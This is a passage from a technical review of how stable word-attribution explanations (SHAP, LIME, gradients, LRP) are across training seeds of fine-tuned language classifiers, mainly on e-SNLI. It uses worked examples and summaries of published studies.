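Vanilla Gradient looks the most stable on DistilBERT, but nearly all of its overlap remains when the classifier is random. That overlap may partly reflect which tokens have large gradients in this encoder whatever the task. Across all four encoders, Vanilla Gradient's average overlap was 68% between two trained models and 69% between a trained and an untrained one. Kernel SHAP has slightly lower overlap between trained models, but most of it disappears when the classifier is random, so it depends more on what the two models learned.

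A stability score therefore needs such a baseline. On e-SNLI, high overlap between the attributions from ten DistilBERT runs could mean that all ten models learned to compare the sentences in the same way, or that the explanation method gives high scores to the same tokens in any model with DistilBERT's encoder.

### Randomness inside SHAP

Kernel SHAP's scores also depend on which sets of tokens it happens to hide. Zafar, Schmidt and colleagues (2021), in *More Than Words*, measured this by running SHAP ten times on the same model and text, and found that scoring whole sentences was more stable than scoring tokens. For DistilBERT on full film reviews, the median gain in overlap between runs was 65 percentage points. Overlap cannot exceed 100%, so the overlap between runs on tokens must have been 35% or less for at least half of the reviews.

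This is hard to reconcile with the earlier study by Zafar and colleagues, where SHAP's overlap on film reviews was 75% between two different DistilBERT models. Two explanations of the same model should be at least as similar as explanations of two different models. Perhaps Zafar and colleagues hid the same random sets of tokens for both models, which would remove most of the sampling noise. If so, explaining each model with fresh random samples would give much less overlap than 75%.

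The problem should be smaller on e-SNLI because its inputs are short. Both studies used about 2,000 samples plus two per token, which gives roughly 11 samples per score for an average-length film review and 95 for the stick pair. LIME in ferret uses only 22 samples per score for the stick pair, so it could be noisier. Partition SHAP does not hide random sets of tokens, so this kind of noise should affect it less.

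In *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) propose separating the two sources by retraining the model with several seeds while keeping the explainer's random choices fixed, then rerunning the explainer with several seeds on one fixed model. They tested this on tables of data, such as loan applications. Retraining generally changed the explanations more in the two datasets with fewer than 1,000 rows, while rerunning SHAP changed them more in the two with about 45,000 rows. For one network on a large credit dataset, the most important feature differed between two reruns 43% of the time.

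Those figures do not transfer to text. To hide a feature in a table, SHAP fills in values from a sample of other rows, and Hwang and colleagues varied that sample. With text, SHAP usually substitutes a fixed token, so only the choice of which tokens to hide is random. Their study's design would still work on e-SNLI unchanged. If two LIME explanations of run 8 differed as much as explanations of runs 8 and 4, the difference between the runs would show little about training.

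Hwang and colleagues also found that replacing SHAP's sampled rows with a few typical ones greatly reduced the variation between reruns. On the large credit dataset, however, the top three features then often differed from those computed with all the training data, which is the result the smaller set of rows is meant to approximate.

### Models that differ before fine-tuning

Ferrando, Gállego and Costa-jussà (2022) included the effect of the pretraining seed in *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer*. They took ten BERT models from the MultiBERTs collection, each pretrained from different starting weights, and fine-tuned them on the film-review sentences of SST-2. They then compared every pair of models by top-25% overlap and rank correlation.

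Their own method, ALTI, gave more similar explanations across the ten models than the gradient methods did. ALTI tracks how information from each token mixes with the others through the layers of the network. It leaves out the classifier on top, so differences there cannot affect it, which may explain some of its stability. It also did better than the gradient methods on comprehensiveness and sufficiency, so it reflects something about how each model works. But ALTI gives only one profile per input, whatever the label, which is a serious limitation for NLI because the same word can count for contradiction and against entailment.

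Ferrando and colleagues did not repeat the test with one pretrained model and ten fine-tuning seeds, so their results don't show how much pretraining adds to the variation. *The Attribution Impossibility* gives a rough idea of how much the size of the change in weights matters. It compares the attention-based scores of neighbouring tokens in film-review sentences and counts a pair as unstable if the order of the two scores often flips between models. With five fine-tuning seeds, 14.5% of pairs were unstable, whether the models were trained for one epoch or three. When random noise changed all the weights by much more than fine-tuning does, 88% were unstable. This is probably an extreme case, because random noise may produce models that no training run would reach.

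### Two hundred runs on news articles

Two or ten runs give only a rough picture of how explanations vary. In *Explanation sensitivity to the randomness of large language models*, Bogaert, de Marneffe and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned CamemBERT 200 times to tell news from opinion. They explained the models with Layer-wise Relevance Propagation (LRP), which divides the model's output among the units of each earlier layer, back to the tokens. LRP involves no sampling, so any difference between explanations comes from training.

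Accuracy ranged from 93.1% to 96.6%, so the less accurate models might have had worse explanations and caused the variation. The researchers therefore also selected the 100 models with the closest accuracies, from 95.0% to 95.7%, a difference too small to be statistically significant on 1,000 test articles. The accuracies of ten runs on e-SNLI would have to be within about 0.6 percentage points of each other to meet the same criterion, because its test set is nearly ten times as large.

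The researchers then measured how well different models' explanations correlated on two short news texts that all the models had labelled the same way. The correlation was 0.15 on one text and 0.39 on the other. Among the 100 models closest in accuracy, it was 0.13 and 0.38, so differences in accuracy explain almost none of the variation. The two texts have the same label and almost the same length, yet their correlations differ widely, which suggests that two texts are too few to estimate a typical value.

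A reader could also see the differences. For one article about a parliamentary motion, the explanations from two seeds emphasised punctuation, conjunctions and quotation marks, while those from a third emphasised political actors such as the parties, the government and the European Union. A simpler model, based on nineteen features such as the number of adjectives, gave identical explanations every time it was trained, but its accuracy was only 88.9%.

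These correlations look much lower than the values in later work by the same group, but the measures differ. A correlation between two single runs includes the noise in both, while a mean explanation averages most of its noise away. If every two runs have a correlation of $r$, the correlation of one run with the mean of $M$ others is approximately

$$\frac{r}{\sqrt{r + (1-r)/M}},$$

which approaches $\sqrt{r}$ as $M$ grows. With 100 runs, correlations of 0.15 and 0.39 between single runs correspond to about 0.38 and 0.62 with the mean. In the other direction, a correlation of 0.7 with the mean corresponds to only about 0.5 between two runs. A researcher who shows users one run's explanation should therefore report the lower figure.

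### Seeds compared with people

People also explain the same answer differently, so some variation between runs may be no worse than variation between annotators. *Explanation Variability in Text Classification* (Bogaert, Escouflaire and colleagues, 2026) compared 100 CamemBERT runs with 41 or 42 people on ten short French texts. The annotators decided whether each text was news or opinion, then highlighted the words behind their decision, using three colours to show three levels of importance.

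When the researchers counted only the most important word in each explanation, people agreed with each other more than the models did, but when they counted all the words, the models often agreed as well as people or better. People marked a few long phrases and left the rest blank, while the models' scores were spread over the whole text. Studies on e-SNLI usually compare the top few words, so this would suggest that explanations there vary more between seeds than between annotators, but nobody seems to have made the comparison.

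The sample may have flattered the human side. The researchers chose the ten texts from 16 that all of the first 26 annotators had classified the same way, and people who agree easily on an answer may also agree on the reasons. The models did not always find these texts easy. On one opinion piece that every annotator recognised, 57 of the 100 runs predicted "news". (It is also unclear how much the seeds varied. The paper mentions that they changed only the order of the training texts, although the group's earlier study, with the same training settings, describes all three sources of randomness.)

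With all words included, the models explained news more consistently than opinion. Their correlation with the mean explanation was between 0.6 and 0.8 for news and between 0.4 and 0.5 for opinion. People were slightly more consistent on opinion, perhaps because opinion writing contains obvious signs such as mocking verbs. Human agreement on a class is therefore a poor guide to how stable a model's explanations of it will be. On e-SNLI, annotators' reasons varied least for neutral pairs, but the attributions for those pairs may still be unstable.

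### A label marked by a missing word

Loncour and colleagues built an artificial task to find out why classes differ. They made 10,000 ten-word sentences in two classes, with the name "John" in every sentence of the first class and "James" in every sentence of the second. They fine-tuned RoBERTa 200 times, kept 100 equivalent models, and measured how closely each model's explanations for 80 sentences correlated with the mean explanation. The correlation was close to 1 for both classes, because in nearly every run the name scored high and the other words scored almost nothing. Shuffling the words of every sentence lowered the correlation only slightly.

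They then replaced "James" with a random word. The models could still classify every sentence correctly, but the only sign of the second class was now the absence of "John". LRP can't give a score to a word that isn't there, and for this class the correlation fell to about 0.7.

Even that figure probably overstates how much the runs had in common. Average scores were highest at the beginning and end of the sentence and around the replaced word. If runs tend to score the first and last words highly, their scores will correlate even if those words had no effect on the answer. Zafar and colleagues' untrained classifier raises the same concern.

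Loncour and colleagues also compared two real tasks. Explanations were more stable for scientific abstracts, which the models sorted into astrophysics and mathematics, than for the French news and opinion articles. The researchers suggest that the abstracts contain more distinctive vocabulary, while the news task depends more on how words relate to each other. If so, stability should be low on e-SNLI, because NLI depends even more on relations between words. But the two tasks also differed in language, pretrained model and average length (148 and 339 tokens), any of which could have contributed.

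### Are explanations of neutral pairs less stable?

The result for the missing name suggests that attributions in e-SNLI might vary more between seeds for neutral pairs than for contradictions. A contradiction has conflicting words for a method to mark, such as "stick" and "empty-handed", while a neutral label depends on support that the premise lacks. This is an inference from a two-class task with artificial sentences. There seems to be no published measurement of seed stability for each e-SNLI label, and the figures from Kamp and colleagues' ten runs combine all three labels.

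There are good reasons to doubt the prediction. The premise of a neutral pair lacks information, but the claim it fails to support is in the hypothesis, where every run could learn to mark it. In the advertisement pair, for example, "beer" could receive a high score. Some words, such as "tall", "sad" and "because", are also typical of neutral hypotheses. A model that takes a shortcut could rely on these as consistently as Loncour and colleagues' models relied on "John".

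Entailment might instead be the less stable label. If DistilBERT learned to predict entailment by default, as Stacey and colleagues' model does when it flags nothing in the hypothesis, entailment would have no marker of its own. The default label might even differ between runs, which would add to the variation between them.

Kamp and colleagues could test this with the profiles from their ten runs. They would group the pairs by predicted label and calculate the correlation with the mean explanation for each group. They would need to include only pairs that all ten runs labelled the same way, and to compare each label with its own untrained baseline, since neutral hypotheses tend to be longer. Repeating the test on models trained without premises would help explain the result. If neutral explanations were stable in those models but unstable in models that read both sentences, the stability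 would probably come from the typical words in neutral hypotheses.

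## Whether unstable attributions are wrong

When two runs give a pair the same label but their attributions differ, it is tempting to blame the attribution method. The full argument goes like this:

1. The two runs give the same labels on the test pairs.
2. They therefore compute the same function.
3. A sound method gives the same scores to any two models that compute the same function.
4. If the scores differ, the method is unsound.

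Zafar and colleagues make nearly this argument. They call their two models "almost functionally equivalent" because the models agreed on most labels, and they conclude that the explanation methods failed the test. The weak point in their argument is that two models can give the same labels without computing the same function.

### From equal labels to equal functions

Two models compute the same function if they give the same output for every possible input. A test set is a small sample of those inputs, usually from the same source as the training data. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, showed that test results can establish little about whether two models compute the same function. They fine-tuned BERT 100 times on MNLI, changing only the classifier's starting weights and the order of the training data. Accuracy on ordinary pairs ranged from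 83.6% to 84.8%, and two runs agreed on an average of 93.1% of labels, about as much as Zafar and colleagues found between their models.

McCoy and colleagues then tested the runs on HANS. Some of its pairs swap subject and object, as in "The doctor visited the lawyer" and "The lawyer visited the doctor". Accuracy on these pairs ranged from 0% to 66.2% across runs; guessing would give 50%. The run at 0% answered "entailment" every time. The runs were much more alike on most other parts of HANS, but their differences on the swapped pairs show that they did not compute the same function.

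The runs also seem to form distinct groups. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes the successful runs as using syntax and the failing ones as treating a sentence almost as an unordered set of words. *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* (2022) mixes the weights of two runs in varying proportions and measures the error of each mixture. Mixing runs of the same kind raises the error little, while some mixtures of runs of different kinds have high error.

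Newer work finds differences that arise before fine-tuning. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compares the word probabilities of language models pretrained from different seeds. The models diverged during training, and only the larger ones grew more alike again late in training.

None of this shows that attributions should differ on an ordinary pair. An attribution depends on how the output changes when that pair changes, so the runs have to respond differently to small changes in the pair, not only differ on HANS. Brunet, Anderson and Zemel (2022), in *Implications of Model Indeterminacy for Explanations of Automated Decisions*, found such differences in models of credit and insurance risk. They trained 100 models per dataset that differed only in the seed, and explained 1,000 predictions with Shapley values.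 Two models had different top-3 features, or the same ones with different signs, between 36% and 72% of the time, depending on the dataset and the type of Shapley value.

They hid the same sets of features for every model, so every difference they measured between explanations came from a difference between the models' functions. In two of the three datasets, disagreement about a prediction was almost unrelated to disagreement about its explanation. A prediction depends on the function's value at one point, while an explanation depends on how the function varies around that point.

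Models with nearly equal output probabilities can also have very different attributions. Müller, Toborek and colleagues (2023), in *An Empirical Evaluation of the Rashomon Effect in Explainable Machine Learning*, trained 20 LSTMs to sort news articles by topic, changing only the starting weights. The average distance between two models' output probabilities was 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1, but their attributions varied widely. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* likewise treats differences in models' labels and differences in their explanations as separate properties, because neither reliably predicts the other.

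### Two clues with the same information

Correct explanations of two runs can rank the same words in opposite orders. Suppose the words "sleeping" and "bed" always appear together in a dataset's hypotheses, and only in contradictions. Let $s$ be 1 if "sleeping" is present and 0 otherwise, and define $b$ the same way for "bed". Run G's contradiction score is $0.9s + 0.1b$, and run H's is $0.1s + 0.9b$.

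| Hypothesis contains | Run G | Run H |
|---|---|---|
| Neither word | 0 | 0 |
| "Sleeping" only | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| "Bed" only | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Both words | 1 | 1 |

Every training and test pair falls in the first or last row, where the runs give identical outputs. All six attribution methods would give "sleeping" about 0.9 and "bed" about 0.1 for run G, and the reverse for run H. The two runs' top-1 words never match, but both explanations are right, because deleting "sleeping" lowers run G's score by 0.9 and run H's by only 0.1. A method that gave each word 0.5 in both runs would be stable but wrong about both runs.

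The seed alone can produce this difference. Because the words always appear together, each step of ordinary gradient descent changes both weights by the same amount. If the weights start at 0.8 and 0, training adds 0.1 to each and they end at 0.9 and 0.1. If they start at 0 and 0.8, they end at 0.1 and 0.9.

Real clues overlap less neatly, but Brunet and colleagues show that a similar freedom remains in linear models. Suppose a researcher accepts any model whose loss is within $\varepsilon$ of the best one. If the features are independent, the acceptable weights for feature $k$ cover an interval of width

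$$2\sqrt{\frac{\varepsilon}{\frac{1}{N}\sum_n x_{k,n}^2 + \alpha}},$$

where $x_{k,n}$ is the feature's value in example $n$ of $N$, and $\alpha$ is the strength of a penalty on large weights. For a feature that marks whether a word is present, the sum divided by $N$ is simply the share of examples with that word. If the penalty is small, a word in 1% of examples has an interval about ten times as wide as a word in all of them. Positive correlation between two features widens the interval further. The data therefore say least about the weights of rare words and of words that tend to occur together.

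More data would not help with runs G and H, as long as the two words kept appearing together. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (Thackshanaramana, 2026) argues that the SHAP scores of two tree-based models should converge as the data grow, because both models approach the same function. But the models need to approach it only on inputs like those in the data, and SHAP also uses combinations that may never occur in the data, such as "sleeping" without "bed".

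When a natural language inference pair contains two contradictions, a model could likewise rely on either one. In the lawn mower pair, one run could rely on "daughter" and "men" and another on "lawn mower" and "by hand".

Redundancy makes it possible for unstable attributions to be right, but does not show that they are. Zafar and colleagues suggest redundant words as one cause of their results. A researcher could check by deleting words from one run's input, first in the order its own profile ranks them, then in the order another run's profile does. If the differences between profiles reflect differences between the models, the run's own profile should predict the effects of deletion better. If it doesn't, the differences are probably noise.

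### What implementation invariance requires

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, call the third step of the argument "implementation invariance". Two networks that give equal outputs for all inputs should receive identical attributions, however they are built. Gradients meet this requirement because they depend only on the function. LRP and DeepLIFT do not, because they pass scores back through the network by rules that can give different results for different implementations of the same function. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) lists SHAP among the methods that meet the requirement.

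The principle is reasonable, but if a method meets it and the scores contain no sampling noise, different scores show that the functions differ, which is the opposite of what the argument needs. LRP is not guaranteed to meet the principle, so some of the variation between seeds that Loncour and colleagues measured with it could come from how each network computes its function.

Text adds a complication, because gradient methods work on embeddings, and a small change to an embedding usually corresponds to no word. Let $p$ and $h$ stand for a premise clue and a hypothesis clue, with 0 for absent and 1 for present. One model has the score $p^2h$ and another has $ph^2$. They agree on every possible text, since 0 and 1 are unchanged by squaring. But when both clues are present, the methods give these scores:

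| Method | $p^2h$: premise clue | $p^2h$: hypothesis clue | $ph^2$: premise clue | $ph^2$: hypothesis clue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vanilla Gradient | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Integrated Gradient × Input | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Exact Shapley values | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

The gradient methods reverse the ranking of the clues without breaking the rule, because the rule also covers inputs such as $p = 0.5$, which no text can produce. That reversal is spurious for someone who only wants to know how the model treats text.

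A gradient can also change a lot when the output barely does, since a function can have small, steep ripples. Unstable Shapley values are better evidence of a real difference between runs than unstable gradients are. If two models' outputs differ by at most $\delta$ for every set of visible words, their exact Shapley values differ by at most $2\delta$ for any word. A difference of 0.2 in a word's score therefore means that the outputs differ by at least 0.1 for some set of visible words.

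### Rationale consistency

Atanasova and colleagues reject the inference from equal predictions to equal reasons, and propose a test that does not depend on it. Their measure, rationale consistency, asks whether two models' explanations differ more on inputs where their internal activations differ more. For models $M_s$ and $M_p$ with the same architecture, it is

$$\rho\Big(D\big(M_s(x_i),\, M_p(x_i)\big),\; D\big(\omega^{M_s}_{x_i,y_i},\, \omega^{M_p}_{x_i,y_i}\big)\Big),$$

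where $M(x_i)$ stands for a model's activations on input $x_i$, averaged across layers and units, and $\omega^{M}_{x_i,y_i}$ is the attribution profile for the gold label $y_i$. $D$ is the absolute difference, and $\rho$ is Spearman's rank correlation over the inputs. A high value means that the explanations differ where the activations do.

For each architecture, they used five models trained from different seeds and five with random weights. These are the e-SNLI results, where random scores have a correlation of almost exactly zero:

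| Method | BERT | CNN | LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.519 | 0.790 | 0.700 |
| Vanilla Gradient, mean | 0.356 | 0.701 | 0.645 |
| Gradient × Input, L2 norm | 0.311 | 0.816 | 0.664 |
| Shapley Value Sampling | 0.310 | 0.789 | 0.657 |
| Occlusion | 0.215 | 0.730 | 0.697 |
| Guided Backpropagation, mean | 0.064 | 0.160 | 0.144 |
| Gradient × Input, mean | −0.102 | 0.136 | 0.026 |

The two lowest-ranked methods are again those in which positive and negative values can cancel. A change in their explanations between runs is weak evidence that the models differ. The other methods do much better, which is some evidence that their explanations vary because the models differ.

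The untrained models make this evidence weaker than it looks. Suppose half the comparisons are between two trained models and half are between a trained and an untrained one, and both distances are always larger in the second half. The correlation would then be about 0.75 even if the method detected no difference between trained runs. The published p-values suggest that each correlation pools about nine pairs of models, but Atanasova and colleagues do not separately report results for trained pairs, the ones that matter for seeds.

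Averaged activations are also a crude measure of reasoning. If runs G and H each had one unit per word, with activations of 0.9 and 0.1 in run G and 0.1 and 0.9 in run H, both averages would be 0.5. The measure would treat their reasoning as identical and penalise a method that correctly gave them different explanations.

Comparing the activations unit by unit creates the opposite problem, because it can make two equivalent networks look different. Swapping two hidden units and adjusting their weights leaves a network's function unchanged, as Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026) explain in *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*. This is a serious problem for networks trained from scratch, such as the CNN and LSTM. It should matter less for BERT runs fine-tuned from one pretrained model, because their units start in the same order.

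Bali and colleagues avoid the problem by comparing attention scores, which describe links between tokens and so have the same meaning in every run. In language models trained from scratch, these scores varied most in the middle layers. Basing rationale consistency on attention scores might make it more informative for NLI, where the links between premise and hypothesis matter most.

Rationale consistency can conflict with implementation invariance when two networks compute the same function through different internal steps. Implementation invariance requires identical explanations for the two networks, while rationale consistency favours different ones. The choice between them depends on whether an attribution should describe a model's behaviour or its internal workings. Attribution scores for input words are better suited to describing behaviour, since they include no information about internal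 steps.

### One run, the training procedure or the task

Whether instability is a fault also depends on what the attribution is meant to explain. Hancox-Li (2020), in *Robustness in Machine Learning Explanations*, argues that explanations should hold across equally good models to the extent that we want to learn about real patterns in the world. Someone who only wants to debug the current model may not need such robustness. For e-SNLI, an attribution could be meant to explain one run, the training procedure that produced it, or the task.

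To explain why a particular model gave a particular answer, a researcher should report that model's own profile. Averaging in profiles from other training runs would blur the explanation, because those runs did not produce the answer. But the explanation no longer applies once someone retrains the model. Müller and colleagues warn against reusing one model's explanations for another, even if the two perform almost identically. Brunet and colleagues recommend telling users exactly what an explanation covers. They imagine a rejected loan applicant who learns that existing credit lines counted against the application, when a trivially different model would have counted them in the applicant's favour.

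Calling the chosen run the "best" does not make its explanation more general. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training* (2023) reports 1,000 fine-tuning runs of BERT-base on a paraphrase task. The top 15% of runs on the validation set were only 0.09 percentage points better than average on the test set. No seed is always best, either. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds* (2025) compares five seeds on two collections of language tasks and finds no support for the popular belief that 42 is special.

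A claim about what DistilBERT learns when fine-tuned on e-SNLI covers every run that the training procedure could produce, so it is natural to report the scores as a distribution across runs. A researcher could give each word's average score and spread, along with the share of runs that rank it among the top k words. This reveals separate groups of runs, such as those McCoy and colleagues found, but it takes more computation and is harder to read.

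A typical run, such as run 8, which Kamp and colleagues chose, is easier to present and is at least a real model. But it is a fair illustration only if the runs do not form separate groups.

An average profile can describe an ensemble of the runs exactly, even when it misdescribes each run. Suppose that six runs are like run G and four are like run H. The average profile gives "sleeping" 0.58 and "bed" 0.42, so a reader might conclude that the models use both words about equally, although none of them does. An ensemble, however, averages the outputs of all ten runs. Integrated Gradient × Input and exact Shapley values are linear, so the average of the runs' profiles is the ensemble's profile. This equality does not hold if the researcher rescales each profile first or combines a token's values with the L2 norm. Reporting an average therefore makes most sense for someone who uses the ensemble,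 which takes ten times as much computation per prediction as a single run.

Scoring a group of words instead of each word sometimes removes the disagreement. In both G and H, "sleeping" and "bed" together score 1, and only the split between them varies. It is more accurate to report the group's score and say that the split depends on the seed than to rank the two words.

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) proposes changing the models so that all runs share one library of concepts, one baseline and one additive formula for the scores. This would make profiles easier to compare, but it wouldn't make them equal. Runs G and H already share the same two clues and additive form, yet their profiles differ.

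Neither a single run nor a distribution over seeds can show which words make a label correct. All the runs start from the same pretrained model and train on the same data, so they can learn the same shortcut. If all ten runs gave "sleeping" a high score, that might only reflect the habits of the people who wrote the hypotheses.

Agreement between different kinds of model would be better evidence, but it is harder to obtain. Thackshanaramana compared tree-based, linear and neural models on 24 tabular datasets. Even when two models gave the same predictions, the rank correlation between their SHAP scores was below 0.5 in 35.4% of comparisons, and agreement was lower between different kinds of model than within one kind. Wide agreement could still reflect a shortcut in the data. For a claim about the task, a researcher should therefore start from the definitions of the labels and the reasons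 people give, and use attributions from several kinds of model to suggest which words to examine. The researcher should then test those suggestions on new pairs that contain one clue without the other.
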